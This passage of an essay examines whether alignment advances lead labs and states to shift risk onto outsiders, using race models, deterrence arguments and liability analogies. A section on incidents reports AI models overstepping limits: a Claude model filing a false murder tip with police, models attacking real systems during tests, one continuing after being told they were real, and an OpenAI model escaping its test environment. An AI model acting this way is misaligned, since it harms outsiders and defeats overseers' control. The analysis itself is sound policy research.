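The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. In the 90% group, that round creates only a 10% risk of a setback (90% × 1/9), so the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from playing safe throughout and sharing the prize. In the 60% group, the player can expect about 103 points. Lowering the maximum from 90% to 60% therefore hardly changes the incentive to take the first risk, although an opponent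 who responded by playing unsafe too would reduce the gain in both groups.

Players paid more attention to their rivals. Among those who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but this effect was significant in only one of two similar analyses. The researchers had not planned either test in advance. If labs behave like these players, an alignment advance might change their conduct less than a rival's decision to speed up.

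The experiment can't show whether people would shift risk onto outsiders, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that real safety failures often harm others. A closer test would add a bystander who loses money whenever a company has a setback, and ideally insure some companies against their own losses. Players might be more careful if their setbacks could hurt someone else, though insurance might make them less careful.

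### Incidents that reached outsiders

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police during a test. The model was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it filled in a police form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description. The police marked the tip as spam and did not investigate. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

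The police and the victim's family were outsiders who had no say in the test. But the known cause was a gap in the instructions. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

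Several other Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and again the known cause was a mistake. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public site and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. A mistaken belief about the simulation may not fully explain the attacks, because Anthropic found that one of the models still took offensive actions after researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real.

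These incidents show that a lab's activities can affect people who have no connection to it. They don't show risk compensation, which would require evidence that Anthropic gave its models more freedom, or checked them less, because it thought they had become safer. A company that had made no progress in alignment could have written the same instructions or misconfigured the same test.

Anthropic's response is more informative. According to Bot Mutiny, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. When the monitoring improves, Anthropic can restore access, which would also restore some risk to outsiders. That would be a mild and fairly sensible form of risk compensation. Outsiders would face more danger than during the suspension but probably less than before it, if the monitoring works as well as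 the company believes.

### Pauses that better alignment could shorten

Trammell's argument applies only to labs that hold back, and in 2026 some visibly did. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October.

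Anthropic has slowed down without an incident prompting it. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company put off the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for them. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had earlier delayed the release of the first Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

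The 2026 delay links the pace of development to alignment. If Anthropic's alignment and security had met the new standard in November, it would presumably have started training then. An advance in alignment could therefore let the company train its next model sooner, although it would still have to improve security.

Alignment advances would not necessarily make outsiders worse off. If a lab holds every model to the same level of risk, the result resembles the k = 0 case in Trammell's model, where safety work does not change the chance of survival. Outsiders are worse off if the lab overrates its alignment methods or relaxes its risk standard because things have gone well, and better off if it tightens that standard, as Anthropic says it has done.

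Beliefs about alignment also affect whether a lab builds AI at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The lab in Trammell's model similarly leaves capability at zero when too little safety work exists. Progress in alignment helps keep such a company building AI, which is good for outsiders if it is more careful than the labs that would take its place. Amodei also denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

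In these cases, the companies gave safety problems or a higher safety standard as reasons to slow down. A lab that shortened its tests or brought a release forward, and gave better alignment as the reason, would be more direct evidence of compensation. But a company might cite alignment to justify a decision it had made because a rival was catching up, so its internal plans from before and after the advance would be better evidence than its announcements.

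The labs' restraint is also easy to overstate. OpenAI's second pause lasted less than two weeks. Amodei calls Anthropic's six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that closeness also makes it easier for a lab to fall behind while it waits. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule and the others respond as they like, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". When a lab decides for itself how long to wait, outsiders can't easily tell whether it started again because the danger had fallen or because of pressure from competitors.

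## What an alignment advance in one state would mean for other populations and rival states

Better alignment gives a government more reliable AI, and other countries then have to worry about how that government will use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two dangers in a rival's attempt to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger every state, or it could keep control and become powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states.

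Alignment reduces the danger that a state will lose control of its AI, but it can increase the danger that the state will use the AI to dominate others, because an aligned system serves its owner. Suppose a state is certain to build superintelligence and has a 50% chance of keeping control of it. If it keeps control, it has a 40% chance of using the system to dominate its rival. The rival then faces a 50% chance of catastrophe from loss of control and a 20% chance of domination. An alignment advance that raises the chance of control to 90% cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10% but raises the chance of domination to 36%.

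In this invented example the rival is still better off, because its total danger falls from 70% to 46%. A neutral country that the owner would dominate only 10% of the time gains more, going from 55% to 19%. But if the owner were certain to dominate its rival, the rival's total danger would stay at 100%, and the advance would only change what it had to fear. (It might still prefer domination to extinction.)

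As with labs, the comparison changes greatly if the state would not have built the system without the advance. The advance then raises the rival's danger from zero to 46% and the neutral country's from zero to 19%.

Whether a well-aligned system would refuse to dominate anybody depends on whose intentions it follows. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect nations to train advanced AI to favour their own interests.

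### Who gains and who is exposed

An alignment advance can be complete, so that the state's systems reliably do what it intends. It can also be partial, so that powerful systems are safer but still not safe. Or the state may mistakenly believe that it has made an advance.

| | The advance is real | It is real but partial | It is only believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developing state** | Gains control and power; exposed to attack by frightened rivals | Gains if it deploys the systems it would have deployed anyway; may lose if it deploys riskier ones | Exposed to a loss of control that it thinks it has prevented |
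| **Neutral populations** | Safer from accidents; exposed to the owner's wishes and to any war between the rivals | Safer if the state's conduct stays the same; otherwise exposed to more risk, with no share in winning | Exposed to the same loss of control, with no say and no way to check |
| **Rivals** | Safer from accidents; more exposed to domination | Exposed to both dangers, and under pressure to take risks themselves | Exposed to loss of control; may start a war to prevent a domination that was never coming |

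Neutral populations have the most to gain from a real advance if the state that owns it has no hostile aims toward them, because they are protected from accidents and lose little. They do worst when the state wrongly believes it has made an advance. That state chose to trust its own researchers, but people elsewhere depend on that judgement without having had a say in it.

A false belief could arise even if no person or AI system was trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI systems do much of the alignment research. Many of the tasks have no clear right answer and are hard for people to supervise, so the results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither the people nor the AI systems notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident in the next system.

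Success could also make governments careless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare this with nuclear deterrence. Because no nuclear war has happened, states behave as if deterrence will work forever, although Rendall and colleagues consider its eventual failure nearly certain. In road-safety terms, such carelessness would be a lulling effect, but most of the people it endangered would live in other countries.

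### Why a modest advance can raise the risk

Partial advances are the hardest case because they may tempt rivals to use systems they had been avoiding. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, formally models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks (the Centre for the Governance of AI summarises the work on its website). In the model, rivals that are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies respond to safety improvements by taking more risk, which cancels some of the benefit or outweighs it.

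In a simplified example, two states are racing to deploy an AI system, and each chooses between a cautious version and a powerful one. As in the earlier example with two labs, each state has a 50% chance of winning if they choose alike, and a state that is alone in choosing the powerful version has an 80% chance. The winner deploys its system, which may cause a disaster that ruins both states. The chance of disaster is 5% for the cautious version and, at first, higher for the powerful one.

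Winning is worth 100 to each state and a disaster is worth 0. The value of losing the race depends on the states' *enmity*, or how much each minds the other winning. Losing is worth 80 to friendly competitors, 40 to rivals and 10 to bitter enemies. Both states start with the cautious version, and either will switch only if it would gain.

| Danger of the powerful version | Chance of disaster: friendly competitors | Chance of disaster: rivals | Chance of disaster: bitter enemies |
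|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The middle column works as follows:

1. If both rivals are cautious, each can expect 95% of the average of 100 and 40, which is 66.5.
2. When the powerful version has a 30% chance of disaster, a rival that switches alone can expect only 63.6, so neither switches.
3. A modest advance cuts the danger to 20%. Switching alone is now worth 71.6, so one rival switches. The other follows, because it can expect 56 by switching and 44.6 by staying cautious.
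4. Both now use the powerful version. Each can expect 56, less than before the advance, and the chance of disaster has risen from 5% to 20%.
5. A large advance cuts the danger to 3%. Both still use the powerful version, but it is now safer than the cautious one was.

Bitter enemies use the powerful version even when it is most dangerous, so every safety improvement helps. Friendly competitors don't think a 20% danger is worth taking. The modest advance therefore does harm only when states are hostile enough to accept a 20% danger but not the higher danger that came before it. Reducing hostility never makes things worse in this example.

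A neutral country would suffer in an AI disaster but can't win the race between the two rival states. If both rivals adopt the powerful version of AI after a modest alignment advance, the danger to the neutral country quadruples. States with more versions to choose from would respond more gradually to such an advance.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that if enmity is moderate, or the lagging state isn't very capable, that state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is closer to the leader, it will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. An alignment advance that only the leader has could therefore be dangerous if it leaves a hostile and capable rival just far enough behind to gamble.

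Other models differ on whether states would hold back at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes four possible outcomes of a race between a frontrunner and a laggard. In one, called Safe Harmony, both states put safety first because the expected harm of a catastrophe outweighs what they could expect to win. By making catastrophe less likely, alignment could put racing back in the states' interest.

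In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't deter anyone. The paper compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state survives by waiting. Suppose a nuclear first strike has an even chance of success, costs 10 to carry out and leads to losses of 1,000 if it fails. By the paper's formula, the strike is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 1,020 (10 plus half of 1,000, all divided by one half). If the losses would be 2,000, success has to be worth more than 2,020. In the AI race, waiting doesn't protect a state, because the leader's failure would ruin it too, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision.

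If states think this way, they already hold back little, so an alignment advance can't make them much less cautious and should mostly reduce risk. But the model assumes that a state can't affect the danger by waiting. In a race with only two serious competitors, a state that waits may well lead its rival to slow down.

### What rivals know about each other

Governments have to guess how far their rivals have got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how such guesses affect safety. In its model, two states start with different capabilities, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The state that performs better is more likely to win the race and use the technology. The winner's safety level is the probability that it uses the technology without causing a disaster that harms both states.

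States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. Which effect is stronger depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how surely a small lead in performance brings victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness makes the race safer unless the race is highly decisive.

In a perfectly decisive race where both sides' capabilities are public, the leader gives up as much performance for safety as it can while still winning. Its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 100%. The lead is measured on a scale where complete safety lowers performance by 1, and enmity runs from 0 to 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 50%, and a lead of 0.09 gives 10%.

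An alignment advance has better results in this model than in the example with two versions. Suppose an advance halved the performance that both states had to give up for any level of safety. The leader could still give up the same amount without falling behind, so its safety level would double, from 50% to 100% with the larger lead and from 10% to 20% with the smaller one. Neither state could use the advance to gain a bigger lead, because it would help both equally, and a very close race would still be extremely dangerous.

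Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens if the loser of the race can cause a disaster too. Both states then take less care, because each bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. An alignment method that only one state has doesn't make its rival's systems safer, and neutral countries are exposed to the risks from both states' systems.

Exaggeration can be dangerous as well. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping to discourage the United States. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Similarly, if a government falsely announced that it had solved alignment, its rival might think a controllable superintelligence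 was close and rush its own project, even though neither side knew how to control one.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states can deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that suspects its rival of trying to dominate the world through AI could begin with espionage and covert tampering. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling systems of data centres, and eventually bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default, because large data centres are hard to defend and would take years to bury.

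They would aim the threat mainly at *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. This process could give one state an overwhelming lead or escape everyone's control. MAIM is also meant to gain time. It might postpone superintelligence and prevent many cases of loss of control, which would also benefit neutral countries.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that, without coordination, whether a state starts a recursion depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. They fear that officials might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

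This makes confidence in alignment dangerous for MAIM. Suppose a government will start a recursion once it puts the chance of losing control below 10%. If an alignment advance lowers its estimate from 30% to 8%, only the threat of sabotage still deters it. Its rival also has more reason to carry out that threat, because a government that keeps control of its recursion could use it to dominate the rival. If the government's estimate is too low, destroying its data centres might save everyone, including its own population.

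The threat works only if the rival can tell what is going on. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons to doubt this:

- **Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress.** The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms.
- **Progress can be sudden.** A lab might make a breakthrough before foreign intelligence services understood what they were seeing.
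- **The work is spread out.** At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, some of them at several sites.
- **Spying can itself cause a crisis.** A state that is watching for danger may look exactly like one that is stealing secrets.

A state that misses a rival's breakthrough may be left defenseless against that rival, but it may also start a war if it mistakes an ordinary cloud computing project for a breakthrough.

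Alignment is probably harder to observe than capability. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't show whether the system inside does what its owner wants. Rivals would have to judge from stolen documents or the owner's behaviour, and a government that wrongly believed it had solved alignment would behave just like one that had. A rival might then attack to avoid being dominated, even though the government couldn't control its system well enough to dominate anyone. The danger from a misaligned system could still justify the attack.

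Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to act. They also think vague red lines can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the grid. Their reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but a policy of striking first still makes a false alarm more likely to end in violence than a policy of waiting would.

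Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack. If that is right, alignment will probably improve gradually too. The danger would then be that a government announced a solution, or a rival believed the government had found one, and this set off a crisis even though there had been no sudden technical advance.

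In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the deterrence argument into three steps. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that, if so, it will sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show that someone can find each step more likely than not and still doubt that deterrence will work.

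The first step of Delaney's argument rests on two possibilities, that China could lose its power to the United States or to a misaligned system. Solving alignment removes only the second. Delaney also suggests judging a joint slowdown, or an American race, by multiplying the chance of solving alignment by the value of the future that would follow. With invented values, this calculation shows how an advance in alignment can move the two governments' preferences further apart.

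Suppose everyone values a shared future at 80. The leading state values a future it dominates at 100, its rival values that future at 10, and a neutral country, which expects decent treatment, values it at 80. Before the alignment advance, the chance of solving alignment is 90% with a slowdown and 50% in a race. Afterwards, the chance is 95% with a slowdown and 90% in a race.

| | Before: slowdown | Before: race | After: slowdown | After: race |
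|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 72 | 50 | 76 | 90 |
| Rival | 72 | 5 | 76 | 9 |
| Neutral country | 72 | 40 | 76 | 72 |

Before the advance, all three countries prefer a slowdown. Afterwards, the leading state prefers to race, its rival opposes racing as strongly as before, and the neutral country still prefers a slowdown but has much less at stake. The table leaves out the risk of war, which would fall on all three. If racing were likely enough to lead to war, even the leading state would do better to slow down.

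### Could a state reassure its rivals?

A government that had solved alignment might promise not to use its power against others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. They use "restraint" to mean not threatening other countries' survival, rather than holding back on risk. The promise would have to hold even if the United States gained overwhelming power, which would make breaking it far more rewarding, and even if its leaders were replaced or changed their minds.

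Patell and Guest think complete reassurance is very difficult but may not be necessary. A rival might be unsure whether AI can bring dominance at all, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether the United States would then destroy other states. If the rival puts each probability at 50%, it sees a 12.5% chance of being destroyed. Suppose it would go to war to avoid a chance above 10%. A promise that lowers the third probability to 25% would reduce the total to 6.25%, which is low enough that the rival would not go to war.

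An alignment advance makes this harder. If it convinces the rival that the United States has a 90% chance of achieving dominance, the total without a promise is 22.5%. The same promise lowers it only to 11.25%, so the rival still goes to war. A state that gains better control over its AI therefore has to make its promises more believable.

Alignment might also give states a new way to make promises to one another. One option Patell and Guest list is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification for how a model should behave. Delaney imagines a version in which the AI must refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard. These promises depend on alignment working, since a misaligned system wouldn't keep them. But a state that can give its system one set of instructions can probably give it another,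 and Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such tight constraints. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances.

Another proposal is for the leading state to share the alignment methods themselves with its rival. The rival's systems would then also be less likely to escape control, and the rival could see that the leader cared about a common danger. The example with two versions can test the first claim. Suppose one state makes the modest advance, which cuts the danger of its powerful version from 30% to 20%.

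| | No advance | One state has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly competitors | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Rivals | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Bitter enemies | 30% | 25% | 20% |

Among rivals, the state with the advance switches to its powerful version, which now carries a 20% risk of disaster if that state wins. The other state feels forced to follow with a version that still carries a 30% risk. Each is equally likely to win, so the overall chance of disaster is 25%. Sharing the method lowers it to 20%, which is better than secrecy for everyone outside the race but still much worse than if nobody had made the advance. Sharing would itself do harm only if the first state would otherwise have left its method unused.

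Sharing the method does much less to reduce the risk of domination. A rival that tests the method and finds it works also learns that the leader's systems are likely to obey orders, which may frighten it more. The method could protect the rival by helping it build obedient systems of its own, which would narrow the gap between the two. Governments might refuse to share for this reason, since a method that keeps a research system under control would probably do the same for a military one. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that in a highly decisive race, a narrower gap leads both sides to cut safety.

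A bargain might avoid some of these problems. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because each side loses by breaking it. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in similar terms, as an exchange in which states get help with peaceful nuclear technology and stay out of a weapons race. But *The IAEA Solution* finds that when technological leadership brings large rewards, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two states, and superintelligence would presumably bring the largest rewards of all. A neutral country would also want to know which discoveries the leader was sharing, because a pact that strengthened both powers could leave that country more exposed.

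### What governments have said

American leaders have mostly talked about winning the AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. The Trump administration has since promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his claim that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. They also cite a New York Times report from the same month in which Trump said that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI.

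China's position looks different, although the evidence is more indirect. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. According to most reports on official Chinese thinking, Mazarr writes, experts there expect a gradual competition in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. According to the AI Frontiers article, China's leading labs describe their aims in terms of the national goal of global AI leadership by 2030.

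None of these statements links speed to confidence in alignment. The American ones cite rivalry with China as the reason to hurry, and Trump's remark about a smart president shows trust in a leader rather than a technique. They also don't mention harm to people in other countries, though Rendall and colleagues note that several nations have given assurances that people will stay in charge of nuclear launches.

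Officials' silence about alignment is weak evidence of how they would act. A government that assumes its AI will obey has no reason to discuss alignment, and it may already be moving as fast as it wants. But officials who have barely considered losing control might hold back after a serious incident. Their willingness to speed up again could then depend heavily on whether someone told them the problem was solved.

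## Whether liability, insurance and rules return the cost to those who create the risk

If the shifting of risk depends on who bears the loss, protected actors should cause less harm to outsiders when they have to pay for it. Rules that forbid the extra risk should have a similar effect. There are some measurements of both approaches on roads and a few cases from treaties, but mainly proposals for AI.

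### Two liability rules and one factory

Suppose a chemical factory runs one production line. Its owners want a second, but an explosion would endanger too many of their own workers. They then build a blast shelter that protects the workers but not the neighbours.

The first line earns £5 million a year and the second would earn £3 million. Each has a 1% chance a year of an explosion that would do £600 million of harm to the neighbours, so the expected harm per line is £6 million a year. A safety system costs £1 million a year per line and halves the chance of an explosion.

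| Rule | Safety system? | Second line after the shelter? | Neighbours' expected harm before the shelter | After the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | Yes | £6m | £12m |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | £3m | £6m |
| Strict liability | Yes | No | £3m | £3m |
| Strict liability, but the factory owns only £80m | No | Yes | £6m | £12m |

Under a negligence rule, the factory installs the safety system, because it would be careless not to spend £1 million to prevent £3 million of harm. But a careful factory owes its neighbours nothing for the harm it still causes, so it adds the second production line. A court could in theory find that adding the line was itself negligent, but courts usually judge how carefully a firm operates, not how much it produces.

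Under strict liability, the factory owes compensation even if it was careful. The second line would earn £3 million but cost £4 million (£1 million for the system and £3 million in expected compensation), so the factory doesn't build it. The shelter then protects the workers without shifting any risk onto the neighbours.

The last row shows a firm that can't pay in full for the harm it might do. A factory worth £80 million expects to pay out only £0.8 million a year per line without the safety system and £0.4 million with it. The system costs more than it saves the factory, and the second line is profitable again. The neighbours face the same danger as with no liability, though they would recover a little of their loss.

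A negligence rule reduces this problem slightly. If the factory had £150 million, it would still skip the system under strict liability, because installing it would cut expected payments by only £0.75 million. Under negligence, the factory would install the system, because doing so would remove the whole £1.5 million in expected payments.

A government can also require the factory to buy insurance for the full £600 million. If the insurer can check for the safety system, it charges £3 million a year for each line that has one, and the factory behaves as it does in the third row. If the insurer can't check, it has to assume that neither line has the system and charge £6 million for each. Neither line is then worth running, even though the first would have been worthwhile with the system installed.

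### Liability and insurance on American roads

American states changed their liability and insurance laws at different times, as they did their seat belt laws, so researchers can test whether drivers are more careful when accidents would cost them more. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared each state with itself over time, using data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998.

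Cohen and Dehejia first looked at *no-fault* laws, which sixteen states had adopted by 1975. Under these laws, an injured person claims from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash, and can sue the other driver only if the injuries are serious enough. Careless drivers are therefore less likely to be sued by the people they hurt. Most of these states made insurance compulsory at the same time, so Cohen and Dehejia separated the two effects by comparing no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits.

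No-fault laws increased road deaths by about 6%, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. Deaths rose more where the law made it harder to sue. But the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant when the comparison covered only the four years around each change, and earlier studies disagreed about whether no-fault laws had any effect.

Cohen and Dehejia used compulsory insurance laws as an instrument to test whether insurance also causes moral hazard. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. Each one-point cut was associated with about 2% more traffic deaths, so a typical law should have increased deaths by about 5%.

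This second result is weaker than it looks. When Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found a small fall that was not statistically significant. An instrumental-variable estimate divides the laws' effect on deaths by their effect on insurance, so the two results should agree. They may differ because the data on uninsured drivers start only in 1976. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once driving without insurance was illegal, but that would have reduced both estimates. *On the Road Again* gives the insurance result some support. Using data from 1982 to 2006, it found higher death rates in states that raised the minimum cover drivers had to buy.

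These studies are moderately good evidence that drivers take less care when somebody else pays. They don't show how much of the harm fell on outsiders, because they count every road death, including the careless drivers' own. Cohen and Dehejia note that Cohen and Einav had found no such drop in care with seat belts, and leave the reason for the difference open. One possible reason is that liability changes what a driver loses by hurting someone else, whereas a driver wearing a belt still has plenty of other reasons to avoid a crash.

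Compulsory insurance also compensates victims who would otherwise get little or nothing from a driver with no savings. It leaves potential victims better off only if the extra compensation outweighs the harm from the extra crashes.

### Making the car less dangerous to hit

A government can also protect pedestrians without relying on the driver's incentives. The European Union has required new car models to pass pedestrian tests since 2005. Engineers fire a dummy head at the bonnet at 35 km/h and a dummy leg at the bumper at 40 km/h, and measure the force of the impact. To pass, manufacturers use softer materials and leave space between the bonnet and the engine, or fit a bonnet that pops up in a crash.

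In 2013 Claus Pastor, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, compared police records of pedestrian accidents with the cars' scores in similar consumer tests. A pedestrian was 35% less likely to die after being hit by a car that scored 22 points than by one that scored 5. Cars with high scores may also be newer and have better brakes, so the design of the front may not explain the whole difference.

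These rules are well suited to preventing displacement because drivers don't notice them. A softer bonnet doesn't make the driver safer, so it gives them no reason to speed up. But the first European rules exempted cars over 2.5 tonnes, including many of the vehicles that most needed them. The tests also don't limit the height of a car's front. In 2024 the American road safety regulator proposed its own head-impact test and estimated it would save 67 lives a year, far fewer than the 509 Tyndall expected from a height limit.

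A rule requiring cars to pass a safety test protects pedestrians of any nationality where it applies, but not those in a country that imports the same model without requiring the test.

### What states owe each other

States have a duty under international law to prevent serious harm across their borders. The leading case concerned a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The smelter had built two chimneys more than 400 feet tall in the 1920s and increased its output. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 on top of the $350,000 Canada had already paid. In 1941 it ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, and it set limits on the smelter's emissions that varied with the weather.

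In 2010 the International Court of Justice described the duty to prevent cross-border harm as one of due diligence. This standard resembles negligence, since a state that takes reasonable precautions has done its duty even if its neighbours are hurt. Victims also need a tribunal that can hear the case, which usually requires the other state's consent.

Space law is stricter. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, regardless of fault and with no maximum. The convention covers only foreigners, the people a government has least reason to protect, and leaves the launching state's own citizens to domestic law. For foreigners on the ground, the rule is close to the third row of the factory table.

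The main test of the 1972 Space Liability Convention came in January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell on northern Canada and scattered debris from its nuclear reactor across a large area. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about a fifth of Canada's costs, without admitting liability. Foreign farmers received less from the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, when no nuclear liability treaty bound it.

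The C$3 million payment probably did little to make Soviet satellites safer. The Soviet Union stopped launching satellites of this type after the accident and resumed in 1980, a year before it agreed to pay, with a new system for separating the reactor core. Embarrassment or the prospect of a larger claim may have mattered more than the payment. In 1983 another of these satellites, Cosmos 1402, fell back to Earth, this time over the ocean.

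### Caps on nuclear liability

Nuclear law usually makes the operator of a power station strictly liable but limits how much it has to pay. In the United States, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Like the American banks that paid for SVB's depositors, these owners pay the same however careful they have been. In most of Western Europe, a treaty requires operators to cover at least €700 million.

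Governments introduced the caps because private companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. In return, victims don't have to prove fault or work out which supplier to sue, and the insurance guarantees that some money is available. But a cap affects incentives in the same way as the factory's limited assets. The operator pays nothing for harm above the cap, so its only reasons to prevent that harm are regulation and the fear of losing its own plant and reputation.

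Removing the cap on liability doesn't ensure that a nuclear operator can pay for the harm it causes. Japanese law sets no limit on an operator's liability, but compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, several times the largest American cap. The operator, TEPCO, could not have paid that from its own assets and survived only with government support.

The European treaties let foreign victims claim on the same terms as citizens if their country has joined. People in countries outside the treaties may have no claim, though later versions cover more of them.

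### Weil's charge for disasters nobody could compensate

The problem of limited assets is most severe with AI, because no company could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed millions, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to sue or be paid. To get around this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers be strictly liable for the harm their most dangerous systems cause. If a system did limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages to account for that risk.

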